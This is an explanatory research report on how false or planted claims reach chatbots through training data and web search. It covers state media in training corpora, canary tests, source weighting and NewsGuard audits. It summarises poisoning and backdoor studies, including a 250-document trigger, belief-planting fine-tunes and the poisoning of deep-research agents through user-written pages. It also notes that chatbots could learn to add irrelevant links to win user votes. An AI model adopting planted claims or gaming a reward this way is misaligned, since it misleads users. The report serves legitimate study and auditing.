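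The cutoff is also inexact. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a developer may have collected some websites long before the official date, so the training data may lack a page published just before it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may also include some material from after the official cutoff, and a company can update a model without announcing a new date. A gap of a few weeks between the page and the cutoff therefore proves little, but a gap of a year is much more convincing.

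Some researchers compare a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff, expecting lower accuracy on later claims because they can't be in the training data. The results conflict even for the same model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 and 49% on later ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it was 73% on claims from before the model's cutoff and 80% on later ones. One reason may be that a new claim can concern an old event covered in the training data. The older and newer claims may also differ in difficulty, so a change in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of training.

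### Turning search off

A more direct test is to ask the same question many times with search on and many times with search off. Suppose a chatbot sometimes states that the invented board game Tarnwick has 43 pieces. If it does so in 30 of 100 answers with search on and in none with search off, the number very probably came from search. If it also does so in 25 answers with search off, the model probably learned the number in training, provided that a control topic rules out guessing.

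If the model doesn't repeat the claim with search off, the claim may still have been in its training data. The model may have learned the claim but not repeated it for that particular question, or it may have declined to answer because it couldn't check. Turning search on doesn't isolate the effect of search either, because what the model learned in training still shapes its queries. Some products don't let users turn search on or off, and a developer version that does may run with a different system prompt.

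Checking for missing links can't replace this test, because a model may have found a claim by searching even if no link supports it. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Google says that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run additional searches, so these claims didn't necessarily come from training.

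Researchers can also keep the model the same and change what it reads. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose articles the model had read, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Since the training didn't change, the articles must have caused the shift. But the researchers chose the articles, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary search would return them.

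A model with web access also won't necessarily use what is there. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than deciding between true and false, and they did poorly even with web search. So if turning on search doesn't change a model's answer, the claim may still be easy to find online.

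### Searching the training data

The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish their training data, but outsiders can search public collections of web text that developers use. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched one of these collections to investigate whether government control of the press affects language models. They combined this search with five other studies.

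About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the collection, or 1.64% of the total, shared runs of five words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases.

Li and colleagues searched a different collection, FineWeb, for pages on the websites of state media, which they defined to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries, but these made up only 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages. That share is probably lower than Waight and colleagues' figure partly because it counts only pages on the outlets' own websites. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) quotes Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, on how the same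 phrases move through newspapers, apps and ordinary websites. A search by web address misses the copies on other sites.

The makeup of the training data can also change without any new propaganda. In FineWeb's English pages, outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 largely to independent publishers starting to block web crawlers. With outlet classifications from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rises from 33% to 82%. All state media made up only 0.19% of the English pages by 2025.

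Finding a document in a public collection shows that a developer could have trained on it, but the developer may have filtered it out, and a model can train on a document without any visible effect on its answers. Waight and colleagues tested commercial models more directly by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models produced the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. The rates were substantially higher when the team repeated the test on newer models. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, although the models may have learned them from copies on other websites.

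### Training a copy with and without the documents

With an open model, researchers can compare how the same model answers with and without certain documents in its training, which nobody can do with ChatGPT. Waight and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on Chinese state-coordinated news and compared its answers with those of the original model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government of the two answers to Chinese questions nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

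Further training on any Chinese text might have changed the answers, so the researchers also trained the model on other Chinese documents. Training on state news produced more pro-government answers than this control did. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

Another version of the method varies the proportion of true and false text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes training copies of a model on collections in which, for example, 10%, 50% or 90% of the relevant passages state a false alternative to a fact. The researchers then measure whether each copy prefers the true or the false ending to the same sentence.

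These experiments can show that documents cause a change in one model, but applying the result to a commercial chatbot takes several assumptions. The researchers add their documents at the end of training, concentrated, whereas a company trains on such documents mixed into an enormous amount of other text. A company also gives its model safety training afterward, which may weaken the effect or leave it intact. Llama-2-13b is also old and small by current standards.

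### How many documents does it take?

Training a model on more text may not protect it from planted documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They report that the attack failed with 100 corrupted documents, but that 250 affected models of every size, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

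The corrupted documents created a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

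Training a model to respond to a backdoor trigger phrase is very different from getting it to believe a claim. The phrase is rare, so hardly any other document teaches the model a different response to it. A false claim about a real event has to compete with everything else in the training data about that event. To count as a belief, the claim also has to appear in the model's answers when people ask about the subject in different words, while a backdoor needs only one response to one phrase.

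The number of documents needed to make a model believe a claim varies widely between experiments. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), it typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and using more helped with the least plausible claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 false facts. Its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so most of the gain came from the first hundred.

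Neither experiment can be compared directly with the figure of 250, because both added the documents to an existing model instead of mixing them into its original training. They also used different models and different measures of belief. An invented term like bixonimania may fall somewhere between a trigger phrase and an ordinary claim. It is as rare as a trigger phrase, and no other page contradicted it before the hoax became known.

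### Comparing languages

If state media influence models through training, answers about a government should be more favorable in the language in which that government controls the press. Waight and colleagues tested this on commercial models by asking the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and they rated the Chinese answer as more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions from real users and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

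The researchers then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly there. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favorable to the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was very free. The researchers later repeated this with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation.

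Even a correlation this strong doesn't show how the language gap arises. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including what ordinary people dare to write online. A company's safety training may also work less well in some languages than in others. And if a chatbot searches the web in the user's language, it will find more of that country's media, so search alone can produce a language gap. The comparison is most persuasive together with the Llama experiment, which shows that training on such text can produce the same kind of gap.

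Small languages may be especially exposed. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, although some of these pages came from independent outlets. A search in one of these languages would have few other pages to choose from, so a model could draw on the same sources in training and in search.

### Do fact-checks in the training data help?

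Good material can enter a model by the same routes as bad material. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unsure whether the claim was true.

The models rejected 93% of claims that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76% of other claims. The overall average of 81% implies that only about 20 of the 63 fabrications had a fact-check, so the comparison rests on far fewer claims than answers. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that have attracted attention, so ordinary news coverage may have helped the models too.

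The researchers checked whether the answers used the particular vocabulary of published corrections, and found that they did when the corrections had appeared early enough to be in the training data. This supports learning in training more directly than the difference between 93% and 76%, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory. A stronger test would train two copies of an open model, one with the fact-checks and one without.

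### Why a model's familiarity with a text is not proof

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so some researchers try to infer from its reaction to a text whether it saw the text in training. This is called *membership inference*. It usually relies on the model's *loss*, a measure of how surprising the model finds each successive token:

Loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it assigned to the second given the first, and so on. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. The model may have trained on the text, but clichés and simple sentences also have a low loss.

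To prove from a low loss that a model was trained on a text, a tester would have to know how often a model that had never seen the text would predict it just as well. That means training similar models without the text, which is possible for small models in a laboratory but not for ChatGPT. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) likewise notes that auditors with access to only a single deployed model can't train the comparison models that the strongest tests use.

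Testers sometimes compare the model's loss on the text with its loss on articles published after the training cutoff, which it can't have trained on. But newer articles mention new people and events, so they would be harder to predict anyway. Even a perfectly matched set of unseen articles wouldn't show how often models that had never trained on the text would have a low loss on it. Suppose half of all such models would, by chance, have a very low loss on the Tarnwick page. A tester could find that 1,000 other unseen pages all had a higher loss and conclude that the chance of such a low loss was one in a thousand, when it was actually one in two.

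A further problem is that a model can learn a claim from writing about the original source. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer that removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still find the name "Harry Potter" more predictable than an equally ordinary name, because it trained on reviews and fan pages. Similarly, a model could learn about bixonimania from news coverage without having trained on the original posts.

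### Why a randomly chosen marker can be proof

A tester can avoid these problems by choosing the marker at random. Suppose the tester writes down 1,000 random strings of characters, publishes one picked at random, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the tester measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from most to least predictable, and the published string comes third.

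If publishing the string had no effect on the model, the draw and the ranking are unrelated. Some three strings have to occupy the top three places, and the draw had 3 chances in 1,000 of picking one of them. For a rank of *k* or better among *N* strings:

Chance of doing this well by luck ≤ *k*/*N* = 3/1,000 = 0.3%

This calculation needs no comparison model, because the tester picked the published string at random and was equally likely to pick any of the 999 others. The result therefore holds even if the model ranks some random strings higher for unrelated reasons. Researchers also express the result as *exposure*, which is log₂(*N*) − log₂(rank). *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that the highest possible value is log₂(*N*), for the string in first place. Third place among 1,000 gives about 8.4 of a possible 10, and each additional point halves the probability of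 ranking that high by chance.

The 0.3% is the chance of a rank this good if publication had no effect, not the probability that the model never trained on the string. The tester also has to decide in advance which rank will count as a success, and can't test many models and report only the best result. If other websites copied the string, a high rank would still show that publishing it affected the model, but not that the model trained on the original page.

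A poor rank is much weaker evidence, because a model may train on a string once without memorizing it. Even a first-place rank shows only that training on the string affected the model, not that the model treats the surrounding page as true.

The calculation also requires the loss on all 1,000 strings, and outsiders can rarely get the loss from a closed chatbot for text they choose. A chat window shows only the finished answer, which the system prompt, safety training and perhaps a web search have shaped. The company behind the chatbot could run the test itself or give auditors the necessary access.

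Without that access, the best remaining evidence of training is an answer that reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt with search off. Zhang and colleagues accept such an answer as proof that the passage was in the training data if it is too distinctive to arise by chance. But a model that has learned a planted claim will usually paraphrase it, which this test would miss.

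## Which sources do search-using models pick and believe?

Suppose two web pages describe an invented board game called Tarnwick, and one lists 43 pieces while the other lists 57. A chatbot that answers "43" may never have received the second page, or it may have read both and used the number from the first. *Source weighting*, the way a system ranks, selects and believes some sources over others, covers both cases. *Selection* is the choice of which pages reach the model. *Belief* refers only to which claim the model gives in its answer when pages disagree with each other or with what it learned in training, and doesn't imply an inner conviction.

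Source selection and belief call for different fixes and different tests. A better search engine can keep a planted page from reaching the model, but once the page gets through, only the model can discount it. Anyone can test belief by giving a model two conflicting passages. Outsiders studying selection on a commercial chatbot can usually see only the links in its answers.

### Which websites do chatbots link to?

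Before publishing their test pages, Liu and colleagues examined the links in ordinary chatbot answers. In March 2026 they asked each of ten chatbots 120 questions, once each. There were 30 questions on each of four subjects: products, technical details, news, and experiences or opinions. The answers contained 17,211 links to 6,356 websites.

Every chatbot repeatedly cited a small group of websites, but some did so far more than others. The 20 most-cited websites accounted for 70.8% of the links from Baidu's Wenxin and 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. A chatbot's links tend to look more concentrated when it gives few of them, but that doesn't explain this gap, because DeepSeek gave fewer links than Wenxin.

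Some chatbots linked to their owners' websites more often than other chatbots did. About a quarter of the links from Wenxin and from ByteDance's Doubao went to sites belonging to the parent company or its affiliates, more than 13 times the share those sites received from the other chatbots. For Tencent's Yuanbao, the share was 14%, about six times that from the other chatbots. The companies may favor their own sites deliberately, or their search engines may cover those sites more completely.

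To compare two chatbots, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = websites on both lists / websites on at least one list

For the 20 most-cited websites, the average overlap over all pairs of chatbots was 0.201, measured as the number of websites on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 with seven websites in common score 7/33, or 0.21, so a typical pair shared about a third of its top 20. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten, while pairs of one Chinese and one English-language chatbot generally shared less. A chatbot may therefore miss a page that another finds easily.

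The map shows which websites a system links to, but links don't establish which websites it trusts. A huge website with pages on every subject would get more links than a small one even if the system treated all pages alike. The researchers also wrote the questions with ChatGPT's help instead of sampling them from real users, and a different mix of questions would change the shares of links. For example, answers to news questions linked to a wider range of websites than answers to product questions did.

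### Does it matter which website hosts the page?

The mapping study alone can't show whether chatbots cite a page because of its website or its content, so Liu and colleagues tried to hold the content constant. They wrote five pairs of articles about little-known places. The two articles in a pair had the same structure, length and timing, and differed only in their markers and in the position they took. One went on a website that the chatbots had cited often in the mapping study, and the other on a website they had cited rarely or never.

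In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited website was the first to produce a link or a marker. If either article were equally likely to come first, this would happen only once in 32 tries. The team then added articles to the rarely cited websites to see how many it would take to match the single article on an often-cited one. The best of these websites needed 20 articles. The worst, a self-hosted site, still had no links a week after the team had published 40 there.

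These counts don't give a fixed ratio of influence between websites, as the researchers point out, because the places, pairs of websites and indexing delays all varied. The direction of the result is more believable and agrees with the strong effect of site visibility in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Neither study can explain the advantage. A search engine may visit some websites more often or rank them higher, or the model may pick familiar names from the results it receives.

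### How many of the cited pages did an AI write?

Chatbots cite AI-written pages more often than we would expect if selection favored careful human work. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which judged 3,056 of those pages (16%) to be AI-generated.

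The true share is probably higher. In the researchers' tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written cited pages, the real share would be around 23%. This correction is rough, because nobody confirmed that an AI had written all 105 articles.

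The paper reports shares of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to count all its cited pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If ChatGPT had the average proportion of readable pages, its share of readable pages would be about 10%, still well below Copilot's.

The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from many other websites, most of which the chatbots cited once or twice. Developers could check a few dozen popular websites by hand, but not thousands of obscure ones.

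The audit suggests that these systems don't reliably screen out text that someone can produce cheaply and in bulk. It doesn't measure planted content, because an AI-written page may be accurate and its author may not have meant to influence chatbots.

### How selection and belief combine

A planted claim has to pass both stages, and the chance that it does is a product:

Chance of appearing = chance that the page reaches the model × chance that the answer uses it once it has

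Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the two factors separately. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report. The Cornell Tech team studied how these agents use pages where the public can add text, such as forum threads. The team intercepted search results on their way to three open-source agents and added a mention of an invented product or business, so it published nothing false on the web.

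An agent called Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs. Its final report named the invented product or business in about half of those runs (30.7% of all runs), and never when it hadn't retrieved the page. Co-STORM cited the page every time it retrieved it, so its own safeguards did nothing at that stage. The researchers designed the test to make exposure likely, and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, so the percentages don't apply to current products.

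How often the agents believed the altered page depended on what it promoted. When the page reached them, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers guess that a new cryptocurrency arouses more suspicion. Removing all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse, because such pages are often the best source on questions like how to cancel a subscription.

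The team couldn't intercept searches inside commercial products, so it counted the links in their reports on the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three links) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's system may not retrieve such pages, may discard them, or may read them without linking to them, and only the last would leave it exposed to content planted there.

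Selecting good pages doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the quality of the cited sources had little to do with whether those sources supported the claims. The earlier figure of one unsupported claim in nine comes from the same study.

### Testing belief with conflicting passages

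In a conflicting-passage experiment, the researcher gives a model two passages that disagree and asks a question that forces it to choose between them. The researcher then changes one thing, such as the named source, the writing style or the number of copies of a passage, and checks whether the answer changes. The model doesn't search, because the researcher supplies both passages.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) found that models relied heavily on how closely a passage matched the question. Many changes in style that make a text more convincing to people had no effect on the models or made the text less convincing to them. The models tested are now old, and the study examined what passages contained rather than who published them.

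In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the publisher of conflicting information. They took descriptions of fictional people, places and products and changed one detail in each to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting tables. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Because the facts and sources were fictional, a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about them.

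The researchers measured how far naming the sources moved the model's answer. For the Tarnwick pages, the calculation would be:

Source preference = chance of answering "43" with sources named − chance of answering "43" without

Suppose a model picks 43 with a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when the table with 43 comes from a government agency and the table with 57 from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes the effect of any preference for the number itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

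In a test of 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. All 13 models preferred a claim with any named source to one without. Most models seldom chose the option to say that the question couldn't be answered, even though that was the correct response.

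A model's stated preference between sources does not reliably predict which one it will favor in practice. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, which gave 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. An auditor who only asks a chatbot which sources it trusts could be misled.

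The experiment gets clean results by using an artificial setup. The researchers measured the probabilities of the two answer options, so the models never wrote a full reply or reasoned step by step. Outside the experiment, false claims are also often less plausible than the truth, so plausibility, as well as the source, can affect a model's answer.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against repeated social media support for the rival claim. They repeated that support in three different ways and measured how much the models' preference changed.

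| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

When the table with the social media claim appeared twice, every model switched to that claim. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a copy from someone new. Naming a second supporter without repeating the table had little effect, and the models still preferred the government's claim. The switch came mostly from repeating the text, not from adding supporters.

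A single claim can appear on hundreds of websites that copy one another, as the Pravda network's stories do. If a search returns several copies, a model with this habit would treat them as confirming each other. Whether commercial chatbots behave this way is uncertain, because they are much larger than most of the tested models and may remove duplicates before the model reads the search results. Duplicates are also harder to remove outside the laboratory, where copies differ in wording and independent sources sometimes agree.

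Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. It worked better to train the model further, which the researchers did by teaching Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer with and without the extra copy. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. In one comparison, the model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for government sources.

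### Familiar names and official-looking text

Experiments with invented newspapers can't show how models treat real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes experiments with real sources, in which models sometimes preferred a source for its name regardless of its content. These preferences varied with the model, the task and the way the source was presented, and simple instructions often failed to remove them. The researchers did not establish where the preferences come from. They could protect users from false stories on unknown websites, but they would also make models more likely to accept false stories on trusted websites.

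Text can look authoritative without naming a source. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarizes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which Omar and colleagues tested how models respond to false medical claims in different settings. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. Some contained conversations from social media and public forums, some real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and others invented cases that physicians had checked.

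Reuters reports in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that misinformation in discharge notes misled the models more often than misinformation in social media conversations. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The result fits the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, but it tests the effect of the source less cleanly. A discharge note differs from a forum post in vocabulary, layout and subject as well as origin. A false recommendation added to a hospital note may also be harder to recognize than a health myth that has circulated online for years. To isolate the effect of the setting, the researchers would have to put the same false sentence into both kinds of text. The models also received the text directly from the user, who might reasonably expect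 them to accept a hospital's records.

### When a page contradicts what the model learned

Most of these experiments use fictional facts so that the model's memory doesn't affect the result. On real subjects, a retrieved page also competes with what the model learned in training. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests in which passages contradicted answers the models already knew. Extending the direct evidence from one sentence to two or three made GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model significantly less likely to keep their original answers. The extra evidence made little difference to older Llama models and an earlier ChatGPT.

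A model's knowledge offers some protection against false claims, but a web page can override it. This creates a dilemma for companies, because people use search to find out what has changed since the model was trained, and a model that always favored its training over search results would reject correct news along with false claims.

### What happens when the search starts from a wrong guess?

People who have seen a false claim often mention it to the chatbot. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how this affects each stage of a search. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and let ten models search these collections and open documents before answering. In one condition, the user included a wrong answer with the question and asked the model to check it.

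The researchers recorded whether the search returned a document supporting the correct answer, whether the model opened one, and whether it answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user suggested a wrong answer. It includes only the models that became detectably less accurate.

| Model | Correct answers | Search returned correct evidence | Model opened correct evidence |
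|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two OpenAI models mostly failed at selection. Luna tended to put the user's wrong name into its queries, which brought back documents about that name. Qwen3-Next usually received the correct evidence but opened it less often. The last three models opened the correct evidence almost as often as before but gave wrong answers more often, which is a failure of belief. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The researchers left out Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

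Luna's and Sol's results may partly reflect the search tool, which matched keywords. A search engine that matched meaning might have returned the correct documents even for a query containing the wrong name. The documents were also only about 18 words long, so the task was much simpler than reading the web.

Telling models to look for evidence against the leading answer had mixed results. Qwen3-Next opened correct evidence more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more correct evidence, so it must have handled the evidence differently. MiniMax M2.5 opened more correct evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A company that only counts how many opposing pages its model reads could mistake a result like MiniMax's for an improvement.

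In a separate test without a suggested answer, the researchers swapped the order of a correct and an incorrect document on the first page of results. When the incorrect document came first, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. The result for Fable 5 was again uncertain. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them.

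Opus 5 illustrates one reason for the difference. When the incorrect document was ranked first, the model never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but it did in 43% of the other trials. The ranking affected the model's answers by affecting which documents it read. This also helps explain why a single false article at the top of the results did so much damage in Shah and Ozgur's *Synthetic Web*.

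### Do users reward links, even irrelevant ones?

Users' tastes could also affect how chatbots choose and display sources. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, built a website where people asked a question, compared answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 and analyzed them with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into scores. In outline:

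log(odds that A beats B) = score of A − score of B + *β* × (A's links − B's links)

*β* was 0.209, and a positive value means that people tend to vote for the answer with more links, after allowing for how good each model is overall. If two answers were otherwise equal, a difference of one unit in links would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% for the answer with more links. The researchers rescaled the difference in links, so one unit is not the same as one extra link.

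The researchers also checked, in a sample of around 800 conversations, whether the linked pages supported the claims next to them. Irrelevant links were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting links were (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Links to pages that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and answers with more links may have been better in ways the analysis didn't capture. But most users can't notice an irrelevant link, because they don't open it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 people in the United States for a month and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews.

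This could affect training, because developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer and then train the chatbot to score well on it. If the votes favor irrelevant links, the chatbot could learn to add them to raise its score. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data, possibly combined with measures of whether the links support the claims. Their study doesn't show that any company has trained on these votes or that doing so had this effect. Researchers could test for the effect by training one copy of an open model on the raw votes and another on votes adjusted to penalize irrelevant links.

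If a model tended to add links, it would list planted pages more often without necessarily using them more. A high citation rate would then be even weaker evidence that a page had influenced the answer.

### What the companies keep private

The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish the rules their systems use to rank and filter pages. Some developers publish general principles for how a model should treat sources, but these don't specify which pages the search engine passes to the model. Liu and colleagues had to build their map because the companies don't even disclose which websites their chatbots cite most.

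A page may be absent from an answer because the search engine missed it, a filter removed it, or the model read and rejected it. A company could let auditors determine which happened by giving them the list of pages its search returned for that answer, their order, and the passages that reached the model.

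## Does web search make chatbots answer what they used to decline?

A chatbot that declines to answer can't pass on a planted claim, but NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) suggests that the leading chatbots no longer decline. It compares audits of ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero, while answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that used to mention a data cutoff or avoid a sensitive subject now answer from what they find online, including pages that propagandists planted.

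A chatbot without web access has no information about last week's news, so it has a good reason to decline questions about it. With search, it can answer, but it may find a false story before a correction. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a claim from June 2025 that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. Britain's *Telegraph* had also carried the story, so avoiding disreputable websites would not have been enough to avoid the claim.

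But NewsGuard compared two months a year apart, not the same chatbots with search on and off. Much else changed in that year.

### How much of the rise comes from answering more?

The rate of false answers is a product:

False answers = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are false

In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions, and 26% of those answers were false, so they gave false answers to 18% of all questions. A year later they answered every question and gave false answers to 35%, a rise of 17 points. If they had answered every question at the 2024 error rate, 26% of the answers would have been false. On this calculation, answering more accounts for 8 points of the rise and worse answers account for 9. Changing the error rate first gives 11 points for answering more and 6 for worse answers. Answering more therefore explains between about half and two-thirds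 of the rise.

This assumes that the declined questions were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful, because a chatbot has most reason to decline when it is most likely to be wrong. If the chatbots would have given false answers to 17 of the 31 declined questions (55%), answering more questions could explain the whole rise, with no loss of accuracy on the others. We can't tell from the published averages which assumption is closer to the truth.

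Debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. On net, the 31 points of non-responses became 17 points of false answers and 14 points of debunks. NewsGuard (2025) announced in its headline that the average fail rate had doubled, but its monthly reports had also counted non-responses as failures. By that measure, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard acknowledges later in the announcement. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The Decoder quotes NewsGuard's view that the old caution gave an "illusion of safety" but left users uninformed.

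Some of the lost non-responses may have been the best available answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malign prompts, typically a third of the total, on the grounds that some real users have an agenda. Refusing to write propaganda for such a user is reasonable, but the scoring rules appear to count the refusal as a non-response, and so as a failure, unless the chatbot also refutes the claim. The overall figures don't show how many of the 31 points were refusals of this kind.

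### Was August 2024 a typical month?

The table gives the rounded results of eleven NewsGuard audits. The last column shows the share of answers, excluding non-responses, that repeated a false claim.

| Audit | False | Non-response | Debunk | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
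| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The 17-point rise in false answers from August 2024 to August 2025 depends on the months compared. August 2024 had the most non-responses and, along with September, the fewest false answers. Starting in July 2024 instead reduces the rise to 5 points, and over that period the answers chatbots did give became more accurate. From August 2024 to July 2025, the rise was 2 points. In December 2024, chatbots repeated more false claims than in August 2025, although they were still declining more than a fifth of the questions.

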